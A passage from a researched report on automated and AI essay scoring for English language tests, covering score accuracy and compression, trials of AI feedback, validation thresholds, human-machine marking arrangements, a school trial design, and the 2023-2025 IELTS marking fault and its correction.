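But the scores agreed poorly with human ones. QWK was at most 0.34, compared with 0.72 between two human raters of the American essays. The models also used a narrower range of scores than the human raters. Many essays with the top human mark contained small language errors, and the LLMs often pointed these out and gave the essay a lower score. Strong writers may therefore get a low score and a list of minor errors that would hardly concern an examiner.

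Mathew and colleagues seem too generous in taking the match between scores and comments as a sign that LLMs can reliably support essay scoring. When a score is too low, comments that match it will be too critical, and the two together will look more convincing than either would alone. A candidate can't use the comments to check the score if both come from the same misjudgement.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to comment on American school essays and then score them. They rewarded one version only for accurate scores and another for good comments as well. An LLM checked the comments against a list of requirements, such as quoting the essay accurately and giving advice the writer could act on.

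| Version | QWK | Share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.618 |
| Rewards for scores only | 0.802 | 0.446 |
| Rewards for scores and comments | 0.803 | 0.679 |

Training for scores alone made the comments much worse. Human evaluators preferred comments from the version trained with both rewards to those from the score-only version in 96% of cases. In one example, the score-only version praised a pupil's essay at length but gave no advice on how to improve it.

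The separation between score accuracy and comment quality is even clearer in the results for one essay question. Before training, the model's QWK was only 0.052, so its scores were almost worthless, but its comments met 64% of the requirements. After training for scores alone, its QWK was above 0.83, but its comments met only 43%. The accuracy of a band therefore doesn't show whether the advice beside it is good.

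"Good" needs qualifying here, because the two human evaluators were engineers rather than teachers, and no pupils used the comments. Even after training with both rewards, the model met the requirement to correct language errors accurately only 48% of the time on that question, and the requirement to quote the essay faithfully only 42% of the time. Candidates would expect corrections and quotations to be the most reliable comments, because they seem to be simple matters of fact.

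A wrong score affects three uses of feedback differently. A missing article is a mistake whatever band the essay deserves, so a comment pointing it out can be right even if the score is wrong. Advice about what to work on first is less reliable, because it may depend on the criterion scores. The decision to book a test depends almost entirely on the band, and good comments about articles can't make up for a wrong band. Lena could benefit from every correction on her list and still waste two months because her band was wrong.

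### What trials with learners have found

The main arguments for AI feedback are its speed and availability. A candidate who can't afford a teacher, or who would wait weeks for a marked essay, can get comments within seconds. Trials with learners suggest that these comments can help, though the benefit varies widely.

ASCD's *How Effective Is AI in Giving Writing Feedback* summarises a 2023 analysis in which Fleckenstein and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of older automated systems, covering 2,800 school and college students. Automated feedback had a medium positive effect on the students' writing.

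*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a randomised trial of LLM feedback, found a smaller benefit. In the trial, 459 pupils learning English as a foreign language wrote argumentative essays for TOEFL tasks. Those who got LLM feedback revised better than those who got none, with a Cohen's d of 0.19. If Writing bands have a standard deviation of about 1, as assumed earlier, that would be roughly a fifth of an IELTS band.

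A new piece of writing is a better test of learning than a revision, because a learner can copy corrections into a revision and make the same mistakes next week. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* also describes a trial in which 269 trainee teachers in Germany wrote about a teaching problem and then did a second task. Two raters marked the second task without knowing who had received which feedback. Trainees with feedback adapted to their own answers justified their decisions better than those with standard feedback, but the effect was tiny (f² = 0.017, or less than 2% of the variation). Their task was quite different from an IELTS essay.

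Some studies closer to IELTS report much larger gains. *IELTS Writing Revision Platform with Automated Essay Scoring and Adaptive Feedback* cites two. In one, by Saira, Jumani and Maqbool, candidates who used AI tools scored about one band higher after a preparation course than before it. That gain includes the effect of ordinary teaching and practice, so it can't show how much the tools contributed. In the other, by Bai, students at Thammasat University in Thailand who used ChatGPT alongside their lessons improved from 5.17 to 5.80, while a comparison group with traditional lessons went from 5.22 to 5.30.

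Bai's result is promising, with a final difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between the groups. But the traditional group hardly improved, which suggests that its lessons were a weak alternative. ChatGPT may also have led students to practise more, in which case the extra practice would explain part of the difference.

AI feedback has also done fairly well against human feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) combines 41 studies with 4,813 students and finds no significant difference in performance. The estimated difference was 0.25 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% range of −0.11 to 0.60. That range includes a small disadvantage for AI as well as a substantial advantage, so it doesn't establish that the two are equally good. Results in language and writing also varied widely between studies. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness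 of AI-Generated Feedback in Enhancing EFL Academic Writing* (2026), only a handful of controlled studies in second-language writing have compared AI feedback with feedback from teachers and other students by measuring gains in writing, while most research has looked at learners' perceptions of the tools.

Combining human and AI feedback may work best. *Human, AI, and Combined Corrective Feedback in EFL Writing* randomly assigned 384 intermediate learners to receive human feedback, AI feedback or both on weekly assignments for six weeks. Their writing was scored with rubrics based on the IELTS criteria. All three groups improved, and the group that received both kinds of feedback improved most. AI feedback helped particularly with grammatical range and accurate vocabulary, and human feedback with coherence and the development of ideas. The study had no group without feedback, so it can't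 show how much of the improvement came from six weeks of writing practice.

People can also check the AI's comments before learners see them. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students on an economics course. Teaching assistants either wrote feedback unaided or received AI suggestions that they could accept, edit or reject. Students whose assistants received suggestions produced significantly better revisions, and the gains were larger when the assistants adopted more of the suggestions. This is stronger evidence for giving teachers an AI assistant than for giving candidates an unsupervised tool, because the teaching assistants knew the subject and could reject bad suggestions, while candidates can't easily judge the advice they get.

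Learners may not use the feedback they are offered. In the trial described in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), the option to request LLM feedback did not significantly raise scores on the final test. The researchers also estimated how likely each learner was to ask for feedback, and those more likely to ask scored higher even in the control group, which had no such option. Motivated learners do better anyway, so higher bands among a provider's regular users may be weak evidence that its tool works.

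All these trials compared different sources or amounts of feedback. None varied whether the band learners saw beside the comments was correct. The trials support using AI comments in practice, particularly with a teacher involved, but they do not show how much a wrong band reduces the benefit.

### Evidence of harm to candidates

The clearest account of harm comes from one candidate's blog post, *When ChatGPT Became My IELTS Writing Coach* (2025). The candidate reports giving ChatGPT the IELTS criteria and 10 to 15 practice essays. Its scores were below what the candidate needed, and they kept falling as the candidate followed its advice. By test day the candidate felt "completely demotivated". The official result was one band above the required score and two bands above ChatGPT's average.

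The post documents distress, but it doesn't show how often such things happen. People with surprising results are more likely to write about them, and a candidate who gave up after the low scores would have had no official result to report. Commenters had mixed experiences. One got an official score in the middle of ChatGPT's range, and another got 7 after estimates of 6.0 to 6.5 and was grateful for the practice.

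A low estimate would have meant Lena paying for lessons and starting work later. One of the readers suggested that a low estimate is not so bad, because being overprepared is better than being underprepared. That argument has some merit for candidates with plenty of time and money.

Wrong scores are more dangerous when students trust them. In *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025), students considered LLM feedback on their essays mostly useful and accurate. The researchers had not yet compared it with a human grader's feedback, so the students may have been right or may only have found it convincing. A high satisfaction rating on a practice website is therefore weak evidence that its advice is sound.

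Sangia cites a finding by Jin, Lin and Lai that misplaced confidence can change learners' strategies and slow their progress in writing. The finding fits Omar's case, though it doesn't show that an inflated band was the cause.

There is less evidence about over-reliance on AI than the frequent warnings suggest. Ramancauskas and Ramancauske warn that over-reliance could leave students insecure about their own language, but the source they cite is a Guardian article about ChatGPT inventing newspaper articles. They also report a survey of 60 IELTS candidates, who liked AI tools but preferred to combine them with a teacher's feedback rather than depend on AI alone.

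Feedback may also teach learners to write for the scorer, though this effect is unmeasured. Ramancauskas and Ramancauske found that long essays and complex vocabulary could mislead early versions of their platform. A candidate who made several attempts could discover this by accident and write the same way in the test, where an examiner might mark it down. Researchers would have to compare learners' gains in the tool's scores with their gains in examiners' scores on new essays to detect this effect.

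The same is true of the financial harm in the two invented cases. Estimates this far off do occur, and they could plausibly lead to unnecessary lessons or failed tests, but none of these studies followed candidates from a practice score to a booking and an official result. *An Early Review of Generative Language Models in Automated Writing Evaluation* (2025), which covers 14 studies of feedback, concludes that research has largely not addressed fairness, validity and ethics, so the lack of documented cases is not very reassuring.

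### Showing a range, or no score

If single bands mislead people, a tool could show a range instead. Sangia argues against this, partly because a single score makes it easier for learners to compare their progress and avoids disputes about which end of the range should guide the feedback. Sangia also points out that IELTS reports single scores.

The arguments for reporting a single score instead of a range are not very strong for practice tools. IELTS has to give institutions one result to compare with a cut score, while a practice tool only has to inform the candidate. Feedback should depend on what is in the essay, so it doesn't need to be based on either end of the range. A single score makes progress easier to follow, but when the typical scoring error is larger than the learner's progress, much of the change in scores is noise.

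The problem with an honest range is its width. DeepSeek, the most accurate chatbot in Sangia's study, was within half a band of the official score for 74% of the answers and within one band for 94.5%. Its range would therefore have to extend one band either side of its own score to include the official score about 95% of the time. Lena would see 5.5 to 7.5, and Omar would see 6.0 to 8.0. Each range only just includes the candidate's true level. Lena would learn that she might already be good enough and Omar that he might not be, which is more than either learned from the single band.

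A narrower range would look more useful but be wrong more often. The range also has to be centred near the right score. ChatGPT's scores were so low that a range of half a band either side would have missed the official score for 59% of the answers. Score compression makes errors larger for strong and weak essays, so a range based on the average error would be too narrow for the people who wrote them, who most need the warning.

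Candidates near a cut score might find a probability easier to use. Suppose a tool gives an essay 6.5, the official scores of essays it rates 6.5 also average 6.5, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.69, as DeepSeek's did. The essay then has about a 36% chance of deserving 7.0 or more. A candidate who needs 7.0 can weigh that chance against the test fee and the application deadline.

The other option is to give comments without a score. This would suit the revision stage, where a candidate can correct an error or add an example without knowing the band. It would also remove the temptation to resubmit an essay until the score rises. But people preparing for IELTS need a band estimate to decide when to take the test, and many would ask another chatbot for one.

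Providers could reasonably compromise by giving candidates only comments while they revise, and an estimated score with its likely error when they ask whether they are ready for the test. This is a judgement based on the size of the scoring errors, because these trials did not compare the options. A provider could test it by randomly assigning users to see a single band, a range or only comments, then having examiners who don't know the groups mark a new essay from each user. The provider should also record when users book the test and what they score, because one display could help them decide better when to take the test even if it doesn't improve their writing more than the others.

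## Checks before a scoring tool is used

A test provider has thousands of essays, trained raters and statisticians, so it can look for most of the errors described so far before any candidate receives a score. A school choosing a practice tool may have only a few dozen essays and some willing teachers, but that can be enough to expose a bad tool.

### ETS's ten steps

In its 2024 leaflet on TOEFL, ETS set out a sequence of ten steps:

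1. Decide which parts of the test are suitable for AI scoring.
2. Agree among the experts on how to evaluate the AI's scores.
3. Take this plan to a technical advisory committee and revise it.
4. Have people score a set of responses.
5. Train the AI to reproduce those scores.
6. Run a pilot and analyse the results statistically.
7. Review the scores for bias, and carry out the committee's recommendations.
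8. Put the scoring models into use.
9. Have both the AI and a person evaluate every response, and bring in a second person if they disagree.
10. Keep checking for unfairness and drift.

Drift is a gradual change in how machine scores relate to human scores. It could happen, for example, if candidates learned to tailor their writing to the scoring engine.

The best feature of this sequence is that the experts decide in steps 2 and 3, before there are any results, how to judge the AI. If they chose the statistics afterwards, they could pick the ones that made the AI look good.

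The leaflet is an advertisement, and it leaves out details an outsider would need, such as how accurate an engine must be to pass step 6 and whether the committee's members are independent of ETS. Step 9 appears to be out of date, since people now seem to score only some TOEFL responses. That makes steps 6 and 7 more important, because fewer errors will be found later.

### The thresholds of 2012

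The best-known pass marks for scoring engines come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, by Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012).

| Check | Threshold | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between machine and human | At least 0.70 | Scores with too much error to be useful |
| QWK between two humans, minus QWK between machine and human | Below 0.10 | A machine clearly worse than the second human it would replace |
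| Standardised mean difference, all candidates | Below 0.15 | A machine that is too harsh or too lenient overall |
| Standardised mean difference, each group | Below 0.10 | A machine that is too harsh or too lenient with one group |

The figure of 0.70 is a convention based on squaring the correlation. As Casabianca and colleagues explain, 0.7 squared is 0.49, so the machine accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. This has no direct connection with the decisions people make using the scores. If human bands have a standard deviation of 1 and the machine's scores have the same average and spread, a correlation of 0.70 means a typical difference of 0.77 bands between machine and examiner. Some of that difference is the examiner's error, but it is still large for a candidate near a cut score.

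The second check is needed because 0.70 can be a poor result. If two humans agree at 0.90, a machine that agrees with them at 0.72 passes the first check but fails the second by a wide margin. The first check can also be too strict when the human scores are unreliable. On the ELLIPSE essays, a specialised system would have failed it with a score of 0.685, even though that was well above the level of a single rater.

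The third check catches errors that the first two can miss. The "strict" program described earlier, which always scored half a band too low, had a QWK of 0.88 but a standardised mean difference of −0.52. The "narrow" program would pass both checks, with a QWK of 0.74 and a mean difference of 0.00, although it scored a band 8.5 essay at 7.5. None of the four checks measures accuracy on strong essays separately, so a provider's program can pass them all and still underrate the best writers.

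The group threshold is stricter because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall average. But score compression makes a breach of the threshold hard to interpret. Suppose a program's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, and its developers have stretched them to match the human spread. A group whose writing is half a standard deviation above average will then score (1 − 0.80) × 0.5, or 0.10 standard deviations, too low. That reaches the limit even if the program takes no account of background. Without the stretching, the gap would be 0.18. The remedy is to compare essays with the same human score.

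In 2023 Casabianca and colleagues wrote that large-scale testing still relied heavily on these guidelines. But the guidelines were written for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. A machine that scores alone needs stronger evidence, because there is no second score to correct its mistakes.

The accuracy a scoring tool needs also depends on how much its score counts. Casabianca and colleagues studied this with a picture-description task in an English test that places school pupils at one of four levels. They added random error to the machine scores for that one task and counted how many pupils were placed at a different level than with human scoring.

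| QWK for the task | Pupils at a different level, full test | Pupils at a different level, shortened test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (original machine scores) | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.74 | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.57 | 3.2% | 10.0% |

The task was worth less than 5% of the points in the full test and nearly 9% in the shortened one. In TOEFL Writing, the email and the discussion post are each worth 25% of the raw points. In a practice tool that scores a single essay, that essay determines the whole result. A scoring engine whose errors have little effect on the result when a task is worth less than 5% could be unacceptable in such a tool.

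### LANGUAGECERT's first validation study

In December 2025 LanguageCert published the first of three planned studies of its automated scoring system. In its Academic Writing test, which resembles IELTS, candidates describe a graph or table and then write an essay of about 250 words. The system combines measured features with a BERT encoder. Examiners and the system both score each task on four criteria from 0 to 8, for a maximum of 32 marks.

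The study used real scripts from 2,394 candidates on 22 questions. The researchers set three targets: a correlation above 0.80 for total scores, acceptable fit in a statistical model of severity and difficulty, and large disagreements on fewer than 10% of scripts. The system met all three. Its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.87 for both tasks, though only about 0.75 for organisation and coherence. Disagreements large enough to require a chief examiner's review occurred on 37 scripts in Task 1 and 38 in Task 2, about 1.5% each. About 10% of scripts marked by two human examiners need such a review.

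The two percentages measure different things, as LanguageCert itself points out, so the gap between them doesn't show that the machine is much better than a human examiner. The 10% is for two examiners' scores before any review, while the 1.5% is for the machine's score against the final human score, which was either the average of two examiners' scores or settled by a chief examiner. These final scores contain less error, so disagreements with them should be rarer.

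The figures for the essay task also show some compression:

| | Human scores | Machine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 18.03 | 17.66 |
| Standard deviation | 6.17 | 5.35 |
| Lowest | 2 | 4 |
| Highest | 32 | 27 |

The system never gave an essay more than 27 marks, although the examiners gave at least one full marks. If the ordinary correlation is also about 0.87, essays that the examiners gave 30 would average about 26.7 from the system. The study doesn't report a QWK, but these figures imply one of about 0.86. The standardised mean difference is −0.06. The system would therefore pass the 2012 thresholds for agreement and overall difference, even though it would score the strongest writers more than three marks below the examiners on average.

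The same figures imply a typical difference of about 3 marks between machine and human scores. LanguageCert doesn't state how large a difference triggers a review, but if differences follow a bell curve and the rule applies to total scores, a 1.5% review rate would mean a limit of about 7 marks. A low review rate therefore probably doesn't show that errors of 2 or 3 marks are rare, and those errors could matter near a cut score.

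LanguageCert acknowledges that its first study had no separate marks from several independent examiners, so the study can't show how the machine compares with the normal range of human disagreement. The second study should make that comparison, and the third should compare groups of candidates. The researchers say the first study is not a complete validation, but they don't say whether the system was trained on any of the scripts. If it was, the agreement would look better than it would on new essays.

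### The evidence for Duolingo and TOEFL

The 2025 manuals for the Duolingo English Test and TOEFL give strikingly similar figures for their scoring engines.

| | Duolingo | TOEFL, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,460 test sessions | 1,914 responses |
| Correlation, machine and human | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Correlation, two humans | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Reliability of the Writing score | 0.93 | 0.87 |
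| Standard error of measurement | 6.2 on a scale of 10 to 160 | 0.36 on a scale of 1 to 6 |

Both manuals report only correlations in their sections on evaluating the engines. Because those sections give no QWK or standardised mean difference, readers can't apply the full set of 2012 thresholds or tell whether an engine is too harsh overall.

The machine's correlations also look a little better than they should. ETS compared its engine with the average of two raters, which favours the engine. Naismith and colleagues averaged the human ratings within each Duolingo session, which could cover one or two responses, but measured agreement between humans on single responses. Scores based on two responses are more reliable than scores based on one, so this comparison probably favours the machine too. Their sample also predates one of the current writing tasks, the summary of a conversation.

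Duolingo and ETS measured reliability differently, so Duolingo's higher figure doesn't show that its test is more accurate. Duolingo compared the results of people who took the test twice within seven days, adjusting for how these people differ from other candidates. ETS measured how consistently candidates performed across the questions in one trial version of its test. Ten of the twelve writing questions were sentence-building items that involve no AI scoring, so the 0.87 is little evidence of the engine's reliability. Reliability can also be high because an engine repeats the same error. If it overvalues a habit such as using rare words, a candidate with that habit will benefit both times they take the test.

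A comparison with scores from another organisation is more informative. In 2024 Duolingo collected official IELTS results from 1,943 people who had taken both tests less than four months apart. The two Writing scores correlated at only 0.54. If the Duolingo score has a reliability of 0.93 and the IELTS score 0.80, two tests of the same ability could reach a correlation of √(0.93 × 0.80), or 0.86.

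The scoring engine does not explain the whole gap, because the correlations for Reading and Listening, which don't depend on essay scoring, were just as low, at 0.53 and 0.57. The tasks also differ, and some people's English will have changed between the tests. Still, the result shows that an engine can agree with its own company's raters at 0.85 while the test ranks writers quite differently from IELTS. Manna and colleagues wrote their manual before the new TOEFL launched, and left research on how its scores relate to performance elsewhere until afterwards.

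Duolingo and ETS both give universities a reason to be cautious about separate Writing requirements. Duolingo found that a candidate's overall score predicts their true Writing level slightly better than the Writing score does, because the overall score contains less error. Duolingo reports the separate scores partly because institutions and governments want them. ETS likewise says the overall score gives the best information for high-stakes decisions.

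All this evidence comes from the organisations that sell the tests. ETS staff wrote the TOEFL manual, and other ETS staff reviewed it. Duolingo employees wrote the Duolingo manual, and LanguageCert published its own study. Outsiders can check whether the published figures are consistent with each other, as above, and a university whose students have taken both Duolingo and IELTS could repeat the comparison between them. But outsiders can't rescore the essays or find out how the companies chose their samples. This doesn't mean the figures are wrong, and LanguageCert's account of its own limits is a good sign, but an independent study with access to the essays and the scoring engines would be much more convincing.

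### Ways to combine people and machines

A provider also has to decide how much of the marking people will do. In England, the rules for regulated qualifications require human judgement, so AI can't be the only means of awarding marks. Ofqual (2026) said in January that AI was "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". This position follows Ofqual's (2024) policy, which the regulator revised in July 2026.

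How much human involvement is enough remains a key open question for regulation, according to Joanna Williamson's working paper for Ofqual, *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026). A provider could truthfully say that humans oversee the marking whether a person reads every essay or none.

Suppose a machine scores 1,000 essays and is wrong by more than one band on 50 of them. The table shows how many of those 50 a person would read under different arrangements. The third row assumes that 25 of them are among the 100 essays the machine scored with the least confidence.

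| Arrangement | Essays a person reads | Serious errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| A person and the machine score every essay | 1,000 | 50 |
| People score a random 10% | 100 | 5 |
| People score the 10% with the lowest confidence, and confidence is a fair guide | 100 | 25 |
| People score the 10% with the lowest confidence, and confidence is unrelated to accuracy | 100 | 5 |

Having both a person and a machine score every essay gives the best protection against scoring errors. The person can notice that an argument makes no sense or that a fluent answer ignores the question, and the machine's score can reveal a tired examiner's mistake. Errors go undetected when both make the same mistake, such as scoring an essay too high because of a memorised introduction, or when their scores differ too little to trigger a third reading. The disadvantage is cost, since the provider still has to pay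 someone to read every essay.

Having examiners re-mark a random sample of essays corrects few individual scores, but it is a good way to find errors that affect everyone. If the differences between machine and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 bands, a sample of 200 essays shows the average difference to within about 0.1 bands. A provider would soon notice if an update made the engine a quarter of a band harsher. It would learn much less about a small group of candidates, who might have only ten essays in the sample.

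Sending only doubtful essays to human raters is more efficient if the machine can identify which of its scores are likely to be wrong. It may be good at flagging essays that are very short or off topic. But Joanna Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI systems do not necessarily reflect their accuracy. The machine may not flag a polished essay with an empty argument, for example. Adding a random sample, as TOEFL seems to do, can show whether the machine is giving wrong scores with high confidence. A provider should publish how often human raters disagree with the machine on essays that it did not flag.

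Examiners can also re-mark essays near a cut score, where small errors matter most. With the earlier program, whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, about 31 of every 100 candidates who write at exactly 7.0 and need 7.0 would wrongly get less. About 24 of them would get 6.5, so re-marking every 6.5 could correct most of these errors. The other seven would get 6.0 or lower and would not be re-marked. This approach suits an exam with one pass mark. It is less practical for an international English test, because institutions require different scores, such as 6.0, 6.5 or 7.0, so almost every score is near somebody's cut score.

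Some providers rely mainly on machine scoring. According to Pearson's *How do you know PTE Academic’s computer marking works?*, the company lets the computer mark candidates' tests once its marks correlate highly with human scores. Candidates' protection then depends almost entirely on the checks made beforehand.

Ofqual is more positive about reversing the roles, so that examiners award the marks and the machine checks them. An essay that an examiner gives 5.0 and the machine gives 7.5 would go to a second examiner. This can't make marking much cheaper, and it won't catch errors that the examiner and the machine both make. But a bad machine score does little harm, because it only leads to an unnecessary second reading. This arrangement is probably the safest way to introduce a new engine, and it also produces the evidence a provider would need before giving the machine a larger role.

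### Questions for universities to ask

British universities have to judge this evidence themselves. In *English Language*, a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, the education minister Josh MacAlister said that universities are responsible for their own admissions decisions and should assure themselves about applicants' English.

Advice on what to ask has come mostly from the test industry. Martin (2026), in *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital*, reports on a Pearson event in November 2026 where speakers said that universities should expect openness and keep people accountable for decisions. Pearson's Sarah Hughes said that the biggest question was why a test uses AI at all, and that it should do so only where this makes the test stronger. IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* contains a longer list of good practice.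 Together they suggest these questions:

- Why does the test use AI, and what does it do better than the previous method?
- Do the essays used in training represent all levels of ability and language backgrounds?
- Did at least two certified examiners mark the essays used to check the machine?
- What does the machine measure, and does this cover what examiners assess?
- When does a response go to a person, and who decides?
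- How does the provider detect memorised, copied or irrelevant answers?
- Who is responsible if a score is wrong?
- How does the test affect the way candidates prepare?

IELTS and Pearson have opposite commercial interests here, so their agreement on openness and human responsibility is somewhat persuasive. But a provider could answer all eight questions with vague reassurances.

The most useful figures a university could request from a test provider are the average difference between machine and human scores at each level, the same figures for each large language group, and the percentage of responses that a person scores. The university should also ask how many candidates at its own cut score would get a different result from a second examiner. If the provider can't supply these figures, the university could require a higher score or set its own short supervised writing task.

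### A trial for a school

A teacher can check a practice tool by comparing its scores with reliable human ones, even though the teacher can't inspect its training data. Suppose a school wants to know whether a tool's estimates are good enough to help students decide when to book IELTS. It could test the tool on 40 Task 2 essays, ten at each of bands 5, 6, 7 and 8.

Equal numbers of essays at each band matter because 40 essays from an ordinary class might include only one or two at band 8. The essays should also be new, because a tool may have been trained on published samples and their bands. The school should ask students for permission and remove their names before uploading anything.

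Three experienced teachers or examiners should mark each essay without seeing each other's marks or the tool's. The school can use the first person's mark to sort the essays into bands, then compare the tool with the average of the other two. If the first mark were used for both steps, that marker's errors would make even a perfect tool look too harsh on strong essays. For example, if the marker's reliability is 0.8 and the average essay is at band 6.5, the tool would appear to mark about 0.3 of a band too low at band 8.

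Next, the school subtracts the human score from the tool's score for each essay and averages the differences within each band. Suppose the ten differences at band 8 are −1.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 and +0.5. The average is −0.65, so the tool seems to score strong essays about two thirds of a band too low. But another ten essays would give a different average. The uncertainty is

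margin = t × (standard deviation of the differences) ÷ √(number of essays)

where t is a multiplier for 95% confidence, equal to 2.26 for ten essays. The standard deviation here is 0.7, so the margin is 2.26 × 0.7 ÷ 3.16, or 0.5. The true bias could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.15 bands. The tool almost certainly underrates band 8 essays, but the school can't tell whether the problem is trivial or serious.

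| Essays at one band | Margin for the average bias |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.87 |
| 10 | ±0.50 |
| 20 | ±0.33 |
| 33 | ±0.25 |
| 50 | ±0.20 |

The school should also submit each essay three times on different days to see whether the score changes. This tests consistency but can't replace testing more essays. If variation between runs accounts for 0.3 of the 0.7 spread (the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total), averaging three runs reduces the margin for ten essays only from 0.50 to 0.47, while using thirty different essays would reduce it to 0.26. If students will get a score from a single run, the school should judge the tool by its first score for each essay, because an average would hide some of the error in students' scores.

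The school can compare the tool's mean absolute error with the error from giving every essay 6.5. If equal numbers of essays are at 5, 6, 7 and 8, that error is 1.0. A tool that can't clearly beat this isn't worth using for scores.

Before uploading the first essay, the school should write down what result would be good enough. A reasonable rule might be:

- The tool may estimate bands only at levels where its bias, including the margin, is less than half a band in either direction.
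- No more than one essay in ten may change by over half a band between runs.
- If the tool fails either test, students may use its comments, but a teacher will estimate their band.

Under this rule, with a margin of 0.5 and ten essays, even a tool with a measured bias of zero would narrowly fail. With 33 essays, a tool could pass if its measured bias were below 0.25. A small trial can therefore reject a bad tool but can't show that a tool is good. It also can't rule out rare, large errors. If none of the 40 essays is more than a band out, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 7%.

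Writing the rule first also stops the school from lowering its standard after seeing the results, especially if it has already paid for the tool. Trying several tools and keeping the best carries a similar danger. Part of the chosen tool's advantage will be luck, so it needs a second test on new essays. In their study of instructions for LLMs, Corsi and colleagues kept 611 of their 764 essays for a later test of this kind.

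Their results also show why a school shouldn't rely on somebody else's trial. At one university, Gemini had the lowest error of all the combinations when it received the full rubric, information about how common each grade was and a warning about compression. At another, it had the highest error when it received the same instructions without the warning. A school's result applies only to its own kind of students and the version of the tool it tested, so the school should record the test date and any version number.

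The rule is still hard to apply to a new student, because the trial sorts essays by their human band and a new student has only the tool's score. In the example, the tool scored three of the band 8 essays 1.5 bands too low, at about 6.5, so a student who gets 6.5 from the tool could be a much stronger writer. The school could ask a teacher to read an essay by anyone who scores 6.5 or above before that student pays for more lessons.

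If each marking takes ten minutes, the 40 essays need 20 hours of teachers' time. Testing 33 essays at each of the four bands would take 66 hours, which is too much for many schools. If nearly all of a school's students need 6.5, it could halve the work by testing only bands 6 and 7. Several schools could also share the marking if their teachers first marked some of the same essays to check that they apply the same standard.

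## Finding and correcting scoring errors after a system is in use

Checks before release can't catch an error that starts later, for example when a company connects two computer systems incorrectly or replaces a scoring model. The best-documented case is the IELTS marking failure mentioned earlier, which lasted from August 2023 to September 2025. The failure was in the program that marks Listening and Reading, which is rule-based and uses no machine learning, so the case is evidence about monitoring, not about the accuracy of automated essay scoring.

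### The two faults in IELTS Listening and Reading

IELTS keeps its test content on one computer platform and marks the answers on another. The first platform sends each candidate's answers and the answer key to the second, which returns the marks. Ofqual describes two faults in this process.

The first was that answer keys arrived in the wrong order. This affected on-screen questions in which candidates choose words from a list to fill gaps in a sentence. Suppose the right answers for three gaps are "coal", "wind" and "steam", but the marking system receives them as "wind", "coal" and "steam". A candidate who answers correctly gets one mark instead of three, and one who swaps the first two words gets full marks.

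The second fault concerned accents and similar marks on letters. The program should have ignored these, whether or not the candidate used them correctly. In some circumstances it didn't, and a correct word with an accent scored 0 instead of 1.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Tests taken in the period | 7,786,614 |
| Tests with a wrong mark | 93,865 |
| Tests with a wrong component or overall band | 63,216 |
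| People who received corrected component bands | 62,794 |
| Overall bands that had been too low | 20,602 |
| Overall bands that had been too high | 1,115 |

In about a third of the tests with a wrong mark, the error was too small to change any band. All but two of the 21,717 corrections to overall bands were by half a band, and the other two were by a whole band.

### Why the faults lasted two years

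The faults affected only 1.2% of the 7.8 million tests. They lowered the average overall band across all tests by about 0.001, so anyone monitoring the average would have seen nothing unusual.

Results for individual questions could have been more revealing. If the key for a question is wrong, candidates who do well on the rest of the test suddenly seem to do badly on that question. Ofqual doesn't give the number of wrong marks per question, so it is hard to tell how clear this signal would have been. An even simpler check is to submit perfect answers for an invented candidate to the live system. Anything less than full marks reveals a fault. This would probably have exposed the misordered keys, and also the problem with accents if some of the answers had included accented letters.

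Cambridge English, which develops and awards IELTS, discovered the errors in September 2025, when it installed a fix to its error-monitoring system. An independent audit traced their root causes to a modernisation programme that began in June 2019. Cambridge English accepted that it had introduced changes without properly analysing what the system needed to do, documenting the design or testing it. It also accepted that it had missed chances to prevent the incident or make it less serious.

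In 2020 it had already given Ofqual a formal undertaking to improve, after earlier problems with marking and answer keys. Ofqual's *CAE undertaking 17 November 2020* (2020) records that the regulator closed the case in December 2022, about eight months before the new errors began. The modernisation programme was under way throughout that time, so Ofqual's follow-up apparently didn't reveal the programme's risks either.

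Ofqual took this history into account when it fined Cambridge English £875,000, or about £14 for each person with a corrected result. The fine would have been higher if Cambridge English had not admitted the breaches and settled. Cambridge English also spent more than £6 million on compensation, customer support and repairs.

Cambridge English promises progress updates every two months and a final statement of assurance by 30 October 2027, in a new undertaking that Ofqual (2026) published alongside the fine. The action plan will remain unpublished, so universities can't check what monitoring Cambridge English has added.

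### Whether to lower scores that were too high

Cambridge English and Ofqual at first disagreed about which results to correct. On 26 September 2025 Cambridge English said it would raise every band that had been too low, but lower inflated bands only where leaving them would do more harm than good. Ofqual replied that an awarding organisation should normally correct every wrong result, to keep the qualification accurate. By 22 October, after talks with immigration authorities, professional licensing bodies and universities, Cambridge English had agreed to correct all the wrong results, including the inflated ones.

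Ofqual's position seems stronger than the original plan, because correcting a score doesn't oblige a university to expel anyone. There was a reasonable case for the original plan, since people with inflated bands had done nothing wrong and some may already have started a degree or a job. But the organisations relying on those bands had set their requirements for a reason, and had presumably turned away other candidates whose English was just as good. Cambridge English gave some organisations details of the mark changes behind a correction, so they could judge whether the person's English was still good enough for the role.

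Cambridge English emailed the people affected in November and December 2025, two to three months after it found the faults. Institutions usually accept IELTS results for two years, so the earliest candidates, who took the test in August 2023, received their corrections when the results were no longer much use.

Everyone affected could choose a refund or a free resit. Cambridge English also refunded anyone who had paid for a One Skill Retake or an appeal because of a wrong result. It paid 26,246 refunds, but only 1,145 people took the test again. It received 270 complaints and upheld 24. Nineteen of the complaints concerned a missed opportunity, and it upheld two of those and paid compensation.

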